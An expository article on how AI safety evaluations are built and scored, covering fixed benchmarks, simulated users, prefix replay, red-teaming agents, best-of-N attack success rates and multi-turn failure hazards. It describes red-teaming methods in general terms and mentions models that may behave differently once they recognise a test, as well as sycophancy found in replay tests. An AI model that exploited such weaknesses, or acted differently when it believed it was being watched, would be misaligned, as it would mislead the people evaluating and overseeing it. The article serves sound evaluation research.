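# Fixed Benchmarks and Responsive Testers in AI Safety Evaluation

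## What fixed tests and responsive tests are

A safety evaluation of a language model tests how the model behaves in conversations where a bad answer could hurt someone. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Its developers then train it further to reply usefully to users' messages. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. A model's output usually depends partly on chance, so the same message can get different replies.

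The model under test is the target model. A turn is one message from the user's side and the model's reply. After one or more turns, a judge, either a person or a second language model with a written marking scheme, labels the reply or the whole conversation as acceptable or not. Judges look for two opposite faults: giving help that endangers somebody, and refusing (declining) to answer a harmless question. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for researchers who build these tests, calls for measuring both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of its recent models, reports the share of responses that stay within policy (the "safe completion" rate) and a separate check for needless refusals.

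Tests differ most in where the user's messages come from. In a static benchmark, the designers write the inputs in advance and every target model receives the same ones. An adaptive interlocutor, which may be a person or a program, reads the target model's latest reply before choosing the next message.

### One user, six designs

Suppose someone tells a chatbot late at night that they've had a bad week and can't sleep, and asks whether they can take another of their prescribed sleeping tablets. They may just be tired and unsure of the label, or they may be at risk. A good reply gives cautious advice about the dose, asks how they are and mentions where they can reach a human, because a bare refusal wouldn't help someone who is only tired and a casual yes could endanger someone at risk.

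The simplest design is a single fixed prompt. The tester writes the person's message once, sends it to every target model and passes each reply to the judge, without responding to the model. Recent models get nearly perfect scores on such tests. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports harmless replies to 99.30 per cent of risky single messages about suicide and self-harm. In multi-turn tests on the same subject, the model responded appropriately 60 per cent of the time, and 94 per cent on Anthropic's website, where a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation) guides it. The single-message and multi-turn tests use different scenarios and pass marks, so the drop from 99 to 60 per cent does not measure the effect of a longer conversation.

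A fixed multi-turn transcript spreads the person's story over several prepared messages, with the bad week first, then the tablets, then the question about the dose. The target model writes its own replies, which stay in the conversation but do not change the prepared messages. If the model asks after the first message whether the person is safe, the second message does not answer. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of 195 everyday conversations with images, works this way. Its judge, the model Claude Opus 5.5, scores safety and helpfulness separately and assesses each reply on the information available at that point, so a later correction does not cancel earlier unsafe advice.

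In prefix replay, the tester takes a recorded conversation and has a new model write the next reply. In the recording, an older chatbot might have spent five turns agreeing that the tablets are the only thing that helps. Both sides of the opening are fixed, and nothing responds on the user's side. Anthropic described a test of this type, which it called "prefilling", in December 2025. It used real conversations that users had shared through a feedback button, in which older Claude models had sometimes handled the person badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91 per cent of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73 per cent and the older Opus 4.1 36 per cent. The new model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, so the test measures whether it can recover from a bad start rather than how well it would have begun. Anthropic calls this test harder than its ordinary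 multi-turn scenarios, but Opus 4.5 scored slightly lower on those, at 86 per cent.

The choice of recording can also affect scores. *TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark of how well models keep track of a user's situation, gave target models either only the user messages or the entire opening from another model's conversation. Scores rose or fell by large amounts depending on which model had produced the original conversation.

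A user simulator is a language model that plays the part of the user. The tester gives it a seed instruction, a short brief that might describe a nurse on night shifts who has been awake for two days, wants to know about a second tablet, and will mention a recent bereavement if asked. The brief is fixed, but the simulator's messages depend on the target model's replies. The bereavement will come up if the target model asks a kind question but may not if it lectures, so two models tested with the same brief can end up in quite different conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes tests of this design for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI's standard tests judge only the final reply, whereas these count every reply and report the share that comply with policy, so a conversation with one bad reply in ten scores 90 per cent.

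A red-teaming agent is also a language model, but it tries to elicit unwanted behaviour from the target model over several turns. In this example, its goal might be a reply that approves an unsafe dose. The agent sends a message, reads the answer, revises its approach and tries again until the judge finds the unwanted behaviour or the attempt budget runs out. The budget is the number of turns, restarts and samples the agent may use on one goal. The goal and budget are fixed, but the agent's messages depend on the target's answers. Results are usually reported as an attack success rate, the share of attempts or goals on which the judge finds the behaviour. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI instead reports a defender's success rate. With a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all n.

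*CompanionSafe* (2026) applies this kind of pressure to AI companions. One model plays a user from a persona card, with instructions to press on a particular safety point. The benchmark generates 1,300 separate dialogues at each of four lengths, from one turn to seven. The target model sees its own character card, the dialogue so far and a standard cue to reply, but none of the test instructions. Withholding the instructions limits evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. The model may still recognize the test from the dialogue itself.

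Finally, a human tester can play the sleepless nurse or try to break the model. Only the instructions and the time allowed are fixed. The method is attractive because a person can notice an odd phrase in a reply and pursue it in a direction the instructions don't cover, but another person with the same instructions will probably pursue something else. Human testing is also slow, and researchers cannot ethically recruit people in a real crisis to see whether a chatbot makes it worse.

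### Whether the tester responds and whether the test is hard

Whether a test is static or dynamic is separate from whether it is adversarial, although discussions of these designs often treat "static" as meaning easy and "dynamic" as meaning adversarial. A static test can script the most difficult messages its designers could find, and a dynamic test can simulate an ordinary, cooperative user. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of test.

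| | Inputs typical of real use | Inputs chosen to be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Tester does not respond | Scripted everyday conversations, as in *DailySafe* | A fixed set of adversarial prompts, which OpenAI ran on GPT-6 Astra |
| Tester responds | A simulated user who explains an ordinary situation bit by bit, as in *TurnFlow* | A simulated user under orders to apply pressure, as in *CompanionSafe* |

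The left-hand column is approximate. Every *DailySafe* case contains a risk for the target model to notice, but most real conversations don't, so the cases resemble typical conversations in manner but not in how often risks occur. Some tests fit both columns. For example, OpenAI describes the simulated users in the GPT-5.5 Instant evaluation as "realistic, yet adversarial".

How to interpret a test score depends on how difficult the test is. OpenAI's main benchmarks for GPT-6 Astra consist of conversations modelled on challenging examples from real traffic, and the company built them around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. It warns that the error rates do not represent average use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) likewise distinguishes measurements on live traffic, which estimate how common bad replies are, from prepared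 tests, which are closer to a "worst case". A hard test can therefore be useful for finding faults and still have poor predictive validity, meaning that its score is a poor guide to what the model does in real use.

Difficulty also depends on which models the designers had available. Attacker models wrote the fixed adversarial prompts in the GPT-6 Astra card specifically to defeat past GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to do worse on them. Part of a newer model's advantage on such a set may come from how the set was made. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that was not used to generate training data. This checks whether the new model had only learned patterns in one attacker's prompts, but it doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage.

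If a model does well on everyday fixed prompts and badly against a red-teaming agent, the cause could be the greater difficulty, the tester's ability to respond to the model, or both. Only a comparison that holds difficulty constant can show the effect of the tester's responses.

### Where the distrust of fixed tests came from

Image-recognition researchers met the problem first. In their field, an adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a classifier mislabels it. Many groups proposed defences and tested them against the standard attacks of the day. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven worked largely by disrupting the signal that standard attacks follow, without fixing the underlying weakness. Attacks tailored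 to each defence defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. One defence's accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 46 per cent to 9 per cent.

Athalye and colleagues concluded that every proposed defence needs testing with an adaptive attack, one built after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. They also noted that an attacker has to find only one way through, while a defender has to show that there is none. The meaning of "adaptive" has since shifted a little. Their attacker adapts to the defence, whereas a conversational tester adapts to each reply. A fixed script written with full knowledge of a model's safeguards would be adaptive in the older sense but static in the newer one.

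Language researchers worried that benchmarks stopped being useful too quickly, because models passed human scores on them within a year or two and still failed simple questions. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) had people write test items against a live model over three rounds, so that the benchmark would keep changing and stay useful for longer. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the idea into a public web platform. People try to write items that the model gets wrong, and other people check that the model really was wrong. Across four tasks, confirmed errors made up 33 to 44 per cent of all items written, with the highest rate in hate-speech detection. Kiela and colleagues argued that worst-case performance matters more than average performance for systems that will deal with people in critical settings.

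People who write test items on Dynabench respond to the model, but once the platform stores an item, it becomes a fixed input for every later model. Kiela and colleagues acknowledged that such items might be unnatural, might depend too much on the model used to collect them, and cost more (about a dollar each for *Adversarial NLI*, against 50 or 64 cents for two ordinary datasets). They recommended testing on all past rounds and on good static datasets as well.

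### The argument over standard inputs

Advocates of interactive evaluation argue that some harms cannot be found in any single reply. The person with the sleeping tablets might return every night for two months, and each answer might pass inspection while they gradually stop calling their friends. Using a fixed prompt also assumes that all users are alike, although people differ in what they know and how they write, and models may adjust their answers to match. The harm in such conversations is a change in a person's beliefs, decisions or dependence, which a judge cannot observe by reading only the transcript. Advocates therefore want studies that measure effects on people, and they count a study with human participants as static if it looks at one reply at a time. They still see a use for fixed tests once an experiment has linked a pattern of replies to an effect on users, because evaluators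 can then check for that pattern with a cheap static test.

In the 2025 workshop talk *Dynamic & Stateful Evals of Safety on the Frontier*, Wong adds that tests of single, isolated exchanges miss covert attacks spread over many steps. This argument is weaker for the question about the dose itself, where a single bad reply could do the damage and testers could expose that reply with one fixed prompt.

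Standard inputs also have defenders. *One Battle After Another* (2025) criticises recorded scripts for missing how a model's earlier replies steer a conversation, but grants that they allow controlled and consistent comparison. Bowman and Dahl (2021) made a stronger case for fixed tests in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, arguing partly against Dynabench. They argued that collecting items that a current model fails is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A new model can score highest by making different mistakes from the old one, because the set lacks the items that would expose them. The test can also entirely omit skills that the old model had already mastered. They proposed better fixed tests, with broad coverage, reliable labels and enough items to detect real differences. They estimated that a few thousand items can separate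 80 from 81 per cent accuracy, but that separating 98 from 98.1 takes about a hundred times as many.

Numbers on that scale are hard to reach with long conversations. Anthropic's guidance suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for a single-turn test but only 100 for a complex multi-turn one. In the Fable 5.1 results, the margin is about a third of a percentage point for the single-message figure and 14 points for the multi-turn figure on the bare model. A responsive tester also adds variation. *TurnFlow* found that scores rose by 7 points when templates delivered the user's information instead of a simulated user, who sometimes omitted or rephrased details. The paper interprets the higher score as a sign of an easier test, since the templates stated the user's situation more explicitly. The simulated user's omissions add noise when ranking two similar models.

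The two sides were closer in practice than their papers suggest. Bowman and Dahl were open to periodic adversarial competitions alongside a conventional benchmark, which is close to the mixture Kiela and colleagues recommended. But both were writing about tasks with a correct label. Kiela and colleagues noted that model errors are harder to establish in free text, and left that problem to further research. A reply to the sleepless nurse has no correct label, so every design above depends on a judge to decide whether the model has gone wrong.

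## What each kind of test measures, in theory

A test score combines many of the judge's verdicts, and the designs differ in which conversations they include and how they combine the results. So two tests with the same target model, judge and topic can produce very different scores that are both correct. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make this point about attack success rates in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They call the quantity a score estimates its "estimand", and they liken many published comparisons to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

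### Three quantities

Call the target model M, and let x stand for one fixed input, such as the sleepless nurse's question about a second tablet. Since M's replies to the same x can vary, write p(x) for the probability that the judge finds a failure when M responds to x. A static benchmark with N inputs, x₁ to x_N, estimates the fixed-input average:

Fixed(M) = [p(x₁) + p(x₂) + … + p(x_N)] / N

Evaluators can estimate this average by running every input once and calculating the fraction that fail. Each input has the same weight, 1/N, regardless of how often people send similar inputs. The average describes a wider class of inputs only if the designers drew their N inputs from that class at random.

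For conversations with a responsive user, the list of inputs gives way to a population of users, U. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of multi-turn research, draw the formal line here: in interactive evaluation, the probability of the next user message depends on the model's last reply. Let uₜ be the user's message on turn t, rₜ the model's reply, and hₜ everything that the two have said before turn t. U(uₜ | hₜ) is the probability that a user from the population writes uₜ after that history, and M(rₜ | hₜ, uₜ) is the probability that the model then replies rₜ. A whole conversation c of T turns has the probability

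P(c) = U(u₁) × M(r₁ | u₁) × U(u₂ | h₂) × M(r₂ | h₂, u₂) × … × U(u_T | h_T) × M(r_T | h_T, u_T)

and the population failure rate is

Population(M, U) = the sum, over every possible conversation c, of P(c) × J(c)

where J(c) is 1 if the judge finds a failure in c and 0 if not. M supplies every second factor in P(c), so the model helps to determine which conversations count towards its own score. If it tends to ask kind questions, conversations about the nurse's bereavement become more probable and weigh more heavily. Nobody can list every conversation, so testers run a sample and report the share that fail. A user simulator gives an estimate for a population of simulated users, which may or may not resemble the real one.

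A hostile tester needs a different formula. Let a be a tester, g₁ to g_G the G goals it pursues, and B the attempt budget for each goal. Write S(a, g, B) for the probability that tester a gets at least one failure on goal g within the budget. The worst-case rate is the highest average that any tester in a class A can reach:

Worst(M, A, B) = the maximum, over testers a in A, of [S(a, g₁, B) + … + S(a, g_G, B)] / G

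The class A sets out what a tester may know and do. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts testers into three families. Some write their messages from prior knowledge alone, some also use earlier exchanges with the target model, and some learn by trying messages on the target and seeing which succeed. A wider class or a larger budget can raise the maximum but never lower it. Nobody can try every tester in a class, so a published attack success rate comes from one or a few testers and is, apart from sampling error, a lower bound on the worst-case rate.

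The score also depends on whether the maximum across testers is taken before or after averaging over goals. Suppose two testers each succeed on a different half of the goals. Averaging first gives each tester 50 per cent, so the maximum is 50 per cent. Taking the better result for each goal and then averaging gives 100 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues found both versions in the literature, sometimes under the same name.

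Errors by the judge distort all three quantities. If the true failure rate is f, and the judge catches a share c of real failures and wrongly flags a share w of good replies, the expected score is c × f + w × (1 − f). With a true rate of 1 per cent, a judge that catches 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 2 per cent of good replies gives a score of 2.9 per cent, and about two thirds of the reported failures are false alarms. Judge errors can also distort rankings. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time but score 46 and 60 per cent, because the judge is 80 per cent accurate on each but tends to make different kinds of error on each.

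### Histories borrowed from another model

Prefix replay matches none of these formulas, because its openings come from another model's conversations. Call that older model M₀ and the new one M. Let q(h) be the probability that M's next reply fails after opening h. A replay test averages q(h) over the openings that M₀ reached, whereas in real use the relevant average runs over the openings that M would reach. Writing P₀(h) and P(h) for the probabilities that M₀ and M arrive at h, the gap between the two averages is

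the sum, over every opening h, of [P₀(h) − P(h)] × q(h)

The gap is zero if both models reach the same openings equally often, or if M is equally likely to fail after all of them. It is large when M fails unusually often or rarely after openings it would seldom have produced itself. For example, a new model that asked the nurse a kind question in its first reply would rarely have agreed about the tablets for five turns, so its sixth reply after that opening counts for much more in the test than in use.

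Replaying recorded conversations that have already gone badly can make a model look worse than it would in its own conversations. Anthropic ran a replay test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, on a broad set of older conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 10 per cent of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5 per cent and Haiku 4.5 in 37 per cent. Yet when another Claude model played the user from the first message, all three scored 70 to 85 per cent lower on sycophancy than the older Opus 4.1. Anthropic attributes Opus 4.5's low replay score to training choices that favoured warmth over pushback, so the recordings may not explain the whole contrast. The replay score is more relevant to a company about to switch its users to a new model mid-conversation, while the simulated-user score is more useful for conversations that start afresh.

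Good recordings have the opposite effect. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark of conversations in which models call software functions, warns that a history of correct answers gives the model examples to imitate and can inflate its scores on later turns. *Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect on four question-answering systems. With a human's correct answers as the history, a system called GraphFlow scored 64.9 on a measure of word overlap and a simpler one, BERT, scored 63.2. With each system's own answers as the history, GraphFlow fell to 49.6 and BERT to 54.6. BERT also did slightly better than GraphFlow when people talked to the systems live.

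Keeping the model's own replies causes a different problem if the user's messages stay fixed. In 100 conversations that the same researchers checked, 23 per cent of the recorded questions no longer worked after the model's own answers, most often because a question referred to something only the human answerer had mentioned. Designers of fixed multi-turn transcripts can reduce this risk by writing user messages that make sense whatever the model has replied.

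Work on imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert, gives a limit on how misleading good histories can be. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a learner that errs with probability ε in situations the expert reaches. Acting alone for T steps, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average. Its chance of making any mistake is at most about Tε, but one mistake can lead it into unfamiliar situations where it errs on every remaining step. If ε is 1 per cent and T is 10, the limit is an average of one mistake per run, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to more mistakes.

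Mistakes do less harm when they are easy to repair. Suppose one mistake adds at most u to the total cost once the expert takes over, and ε describes the learner's error rate in situations it reaches itself. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most uTε. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small. By analogy, good borrowed histories should mislead most about conversations in which an early bad reply is hard to undo.

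In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took 237 conversations about ordinary tasks, such as coding and mathematics, in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. They replaced one earlier reply at a time with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model continue from there. Most replacements changed nothing, but 63.7 per cent of the conversations contained at least one reply whose removal improved the final score. Some of that improvement could come from the model getting another try, although a control on one model found a gain beyond that. The user's messages stayed as recorded, so the experiment doesn't measure how a changed reply would affect what the user says next.

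In principle, testers can correct for borrowed histories by reweighting. *Advances and Challenges in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2021) gives the standard method, which is to multiply each recorded result by the probability of that conversation under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. The probabilities of the user's messages cancel, because the same user would respond to the same history in the same way, leaving the product of one ratio per reply. If M is half as likely as M₀ to give each of five recorded replies, the recording gets a weight of 1/32, and if M is twice as likely, the weight is 32. A few recordings soon dominate the average. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the number of recordings needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps, a problem that *Breaking the Curse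 of Horizon* (2018) named and tried to overcome. For long chatbot conversations, running new ones will usually be easier.

### Fifty attempts at the same request

Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 dangerous requests, once each, and gets 20 harmful replies, a failure rate of 2 per cent. The tester then sends each request 50 times and counts it as broken if any of the 50 replies is harmful.

Suppose each request has a 2 per cent chance of producing a harmful reply on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that the model answers a request safely all 50 times is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent, so the tester can expect at least one harmful reply to about 64 per cent of the requests. If instead the same 20 requests always produce a harmful reply and the other 980 never do, the rate after 50 attempts is still 2 per cent. With one attempt per request, the expected rate is 2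 per cent in both cases.

Most models will fall between these two extremes. After K attempts, the expected share of broken requests is the average of 1 − (1 − p(x))^K across requests. For a given single-attempt average, this share is highest when every request has the same risk and lowest when a few requests always fail and the rest never do. If a tenth of the requests have a 20 per cent chance each and the rest have none, the single-attempt rate is again 2 per cent, and the 50-attempt rate is 10 per cent. Sending each request twice would distinguish the two extremes. If every request has a 2 per cent risk, about 0.4 requests in 1,000 should produce a harmful reply both times, compared with 20 if the same ones always fail.

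Chouldechova and colleagues observed the difference in Llama 2, an older open model. They sampled 49 replies to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings for the randomness of the output. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20 per cent except under the most random settings, while the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with randomness. More randomness lowered the success probability of many requests but raised others slightly above zero, and 49 attempts can make success likely even when the chance per attempt is small. They also re-examined a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89 per cent with 392 replies per request to choose from, and another scored 31 per cent with only one. If each reply has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 replies is 98 per cent.

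In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the spread of risk across requests to forecast attack success rates at higher numbers of attempts. In their model, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts shrinks in proportion to N^(−α) when N is large. The exponent α is small when many requests have a failure probability very close to zero. At α = 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts halve the unbroken share. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The ranking of attack methods can also change with the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, one method started behind another but had overtaken it by 15 attempts.

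These formulas treat attempts as independent draws. A red-teaming agent that learns from each refusal can do better than the formulas predict, and one that keeps pursuing a hopeless approach can do worse.

Small probabilities accumulate even without a hostile tester. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas deployed models receive billions a day. If p(x) is the probability that query x produces a failure, the chance of at least one failure among n queries is 1 minus the product of their (1 − p(x)) values. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives a similar formula for the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds a risk threshold. If one query in 10,000 is that risky, a random test of 100 queries has a 1 per cent chance of including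 one, while 10,000 queries from real users have a 63 per cent chance. The test can therefore miss the problem even though its queries come from the same distribution as real use.

### Ten turns with two models

Failures also accumulate within a conversation. Let k(t) be the chance that a model fails on turn t if it has not failed earlier, which statisticians call the hazard. The chance of getting through T turns without a failure is

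[1 − k(1)] × [1 − k(2)] × … × [1 − k(T)]

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) uses this formula to study when models abandon correct answers under user pressure. The formula also shows how a first-turn ranking can mislead. Suppose model A has a 1 per cent hazard on turn one, rising by a percentage point each turn, and model B has a steady 3 per cent hazard.

| Turn | A: hazard on this turn | A: failed so far | B: hazard on this turn | B: failed so far |
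|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.0% | 3% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 3% | 5.9% | 3% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 5% | 14.2% | 3% | 14.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 43.5% | 3% | 26.3% |

A looks three times as safe as B on the first turn, but the two are almost level after five turns. After ten, A has failed in 43.5 per cent of conversations and B in 26.3 per cent. Such reversals sometimes occur in practice. Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, found that 4 of 28 pairs of models changed order when ranked by the rate of later failure after a safe start instead of the rate of unsafe medical advice on turn one.

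Some tests, including OpenAI's simulated-user tests, measure another quantity, the share of replies that are bad. *TRACE* (2026) proves that the share of conversations with at least one bad reply cannot exceed the average number of bad replies per conversation. The true share may be far lower because, as with repeated attempts, the average does not show how failures cluster. If 3 per cent of replies are bad in ten-turn conversations, for example, they could make up every reply in 3 per cent of conversations or just one reply in each of 30 per cent.

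### When one turn is enough

A first-turn score can predict how often whole conversations fail, and it does so best when a model fails either on the first turn or not at all. Suppose 3 per cent of users open with a situation that the model always mishandles, and it never mishandles anyone else. The hazard is then zero from turn two onward, so the failure rate is 3 per cent for conversations of any length. Conversations in which the user asks a blunt question about a dose, reads the answer and leaves may come close to this.

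Ranking two models by failure rate requires less information than predicting the rates. If the model with the lower hazard on turn one also has the lower hazard on every later turn, it must fail in fewer conversations, because each factor in its survival formula is larger. Model A stops meeting this condition after turn three. Predicting a failure rate requires knowing how the hazard changes from turn to turn. If the hazard is a constant k, the failure rate over T turns is 1 − (1 − k)^T.

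Survival analysis often assumes that hazards are proportional, so that a factor that doubles the risk on turn one also doubles it on turn eight. If hazards were proportional across models, the models' ranking would stay the same from turn to turn. *Time-To-Inconsistency* tested the assumption on 36,951 turns from nine models and found that it failed for key measures of how far the user's messages drifted from what came before. These violations concern features of the conversation rather than the order of the models, so they are only indirect evidence against single-turn rankings.

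The test inputs must also resemble the openings of real conversations, and the judge must apply the same standard to a single reply as to a whole conversation. A list of direct requests for dangerous information measures the first-turn rate for people who ask directly, but it may be a poor guide to the rate for people who start by describing a bad week.

A guarantee for single turns can be extended to a conversation, but it weakens quickly. If a model is safe with probability at least 99 per cent on every turn, after every possible history, it is safe for ten turns with probability at least 90 per cent and for fifty turns with probability at least 60 per cent. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) derives tighter guarantees by modelling how conversations move between types of content, and six models it tested were safer than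 those guarantees. The 99 per cent condition is hard to establish because it must hold after every possible history, and a benchmark of opening messages tests a model only when there are no earlier turns.

### When the worst case says little about ordinary use

If the class of testers includes ordinary users, and the goals, judge and number of turns are the same, the population failure rate cannot exceed the worst-case rate. A developer who knew that the worst-case rate was 1 per cent would therefore know that ordinary conversations fail at most 1 per cent of the time. But a red-teaming agent gives only a lower bound on the worst-case rate. If it succeeds 1 per cent of the time, it may have missed a weakness that users run into every day. Even an agent that always succeeds may have found a conversation that no ordinary user would produce.

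A worst-case score can favour a model that is much less safe for ordinary users. One model might fail only after a peculiar sequence of messages, which ordinary users produce once in ten million conversations. A capable tester finds the sequence and succeeds on every goal. The same tester succeeds on only 40 per cent of goals against a second model, which gives poor advice in 1 per cent of everyday conversations. The second model therefore gets the better score. If the tester's budget is so large that every model eventually fails on every goal, the score no longer ranks the models.

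Worst-case and ordinary-use tests may also detect different failures. For example, most red-teaming agents would fail to get harmful output from a model that refuses every request, but that model would be useless to most ordinary users.

Comparisons between topics are especially weak. Chouldechova and colleagues note that a higher success rate for one kind of harm than for another may mean only that the testers wrote easier requests for it. The comparison becomes meaningful if both sets of requests come from real users, because the two rates then measure how often the model complies with each kind of request in actual use.

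The worst case comes closer to ordinary use when the users of concern are attackers, or when someone publishes a successful method and others copy it. Copying can make the once-in-ten-million sequence common within days. This changes U but not the model, so a population failure rate measured before publication no longer applies.

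## Results from tests with fixed inputs

Anthropic uses safety scores to help decide whether to release a model, which safeguards to add and what to work on next. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built, so the claim depends on the quality of those tests. Building and running a static benchmark takes five steps, each of which affects the score.

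### From a list of hazards to a score

A benchmark's designers first decide which harms to cover. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024), from the industry consortium MLCommons, defines 13 categories of hazard but has tests for only seven. A model could get a perfect score on that version without being tested on the other six.

MLCommons made 43,090 prompts by putting different words into sentence templates. Templates make it easy to produce a large test, but a model may get 50 questions all right or all wrong if they differ only in the name of a drug, so such questions can provide much less information than 50 written separately. Some prompts request something harmful outright, while others have an innocent purpose but carry a high risk of accidental harm, such as Anthropic's example of a question about the right dose of a drug.

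The testers then send every prompt to every target model under the same settings. They choose whether to include a system prompt, whether to show worked examples first, and how random the replies should be. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks without worked examples and at a fairly high randomness setting. They sampled 1,000 items from any benchmark that had more than that.

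These choices can change the order of the models. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings, made without examples, with those from HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a collection of benchmarks from Stanford University that shows models examples. On four benchmarks that require the model's written answer to match a label exactly, the average rank correlation was only 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. On ten other benchmarks it was 0.74. These figures are rough because only three models appeared in both datasets. The low correlation is probably because models that saw no examples put their answers in the wrong format.

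Judging is simple for multiple-choice questions, because a program can compare the answer with a key. Free-text replies need a judge.

Finally, the testers combine the verdicts into one number. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) traces this practice to capability testing, where the highest score defines the state of the art and leaderboards encourage competition. A plain average suits safety less well because it counts advice that could kill someone the same as a rude joke. AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark that followed version 0.5, gives each system one of five grades from Poor to Excellent. A grade is easy for a buyer to understand, but it hides any difference between two systems in the same band. AILuminate also tests only single exchanges.

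### HELM Safety

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combined five existing benchmarks and ran them on 24 models. The collection covers six risks: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 58,492 questions about social bias | Multiple-choice accuracy and a bias score |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 plainly unsafe requests | A judge model rates harmfulness |
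| HarmBench | 321 unsafe requests | A judge model rates harmfulness |
| Anthropic Red Team | 38,961 attacks | A judge model rates harmfulness |
| XSTest | 450 prompts, some safe and some unsafe | A judge model rates helpfulness and harmfulness |

Kaiyom and colleagues wanted a standard public record because developers' own reporting was patchy. They listed which of the 24 models already had published results on the five benchmarks. Only 17 of the 120 model-benchmark pairs had a full evaluation of the current model, and 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, had no published results on any of the five.

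The same benchmark name can refer to different tests. The original HarmBench applies 16 attack methods to each request and uses its own judge. According to AIMS's *HarmBench*, a page from a Stanford lab that publishes benchmark data, HELM sends the requests directly and uses a different judge. The Anthropic Red Team attacks come from live conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave. HELM reuses the transcripts as fixed inputs, which turns a responsive test into a static one.

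By version 1.17.0, HELM's safety leaderboard had data on 81 models, and it is unlikely to grow much further. According to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, the project went into maintenance on 1 June 2026. Stanford keeps the existing results online but no longer plans to add evaluations to the official leaderboards.

### What identical inputs make possible

Giving two models the same prompts makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose models A and B each answer the same 1,000 prompts, and A fails 30 while B fails 20. Both fail 15 of the same prompts, so A alone fails 15 and B alone fails 5. If the models were equally safe, each of these 20 failures would be equally likely to come from either model, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would happen about 4 per cent of the time. If each model had instead received its own random set of 1,000 prompts, a gap of 10 or more failures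 would happen by chance about 15 per cent of the time, so the same totals would be much weaker evidence. With a responsive tester, the two models share only a seed instruction, so their results are less closely matched.

Static tests also take little computing. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on H200 chips, a type of data-centre AI processor, to collect their whole dataset, or about 21 minutes per model on each benchmark. This excludes any computing that the developers of closed models did on their own servers. SimpleSafetyTests needs only 100 replies per model.

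Developers can rerun fixed inputs after every change to a model, which software engineers call regression testing. Anthropic notes that teams building AI agents can get surprisingly far with manual testing and intuition. Trouble often starts when users complain that the agent feels worse after an update. With a saved set of tasks, the team can compare the old and new versions and see which tasks the new one fails.

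Outsiders can check the results too, if the testers release them item by item. AIMS provides 32,400 graded HarmBench replies, 400 from each of the 81 models. It fitted a simple statistical model to them, in which the probability that a target model passes an item is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − z)))

where θ is the target model's overall tendency to pass and z is the item's difficulty. AIMS estimated these values from 80 per cent of the replies and tried to predict the rest. Given one pass and one failure at random from the held-out replies, the formula assigned the higher probability to the pass 92 per cent of the time. Such an analysis needs a grid in which every model answers the same items, which conversations with a responsive tester can't provide.

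### Tests that most models now pass

A benchmark is saturated when so many models score near the top that it no longer distinguishes between them. AIMS marks four parts of HELM Safety as saturated: HarmBench, Anthropic Red Team, SimpleSafetyTests and XSTest.

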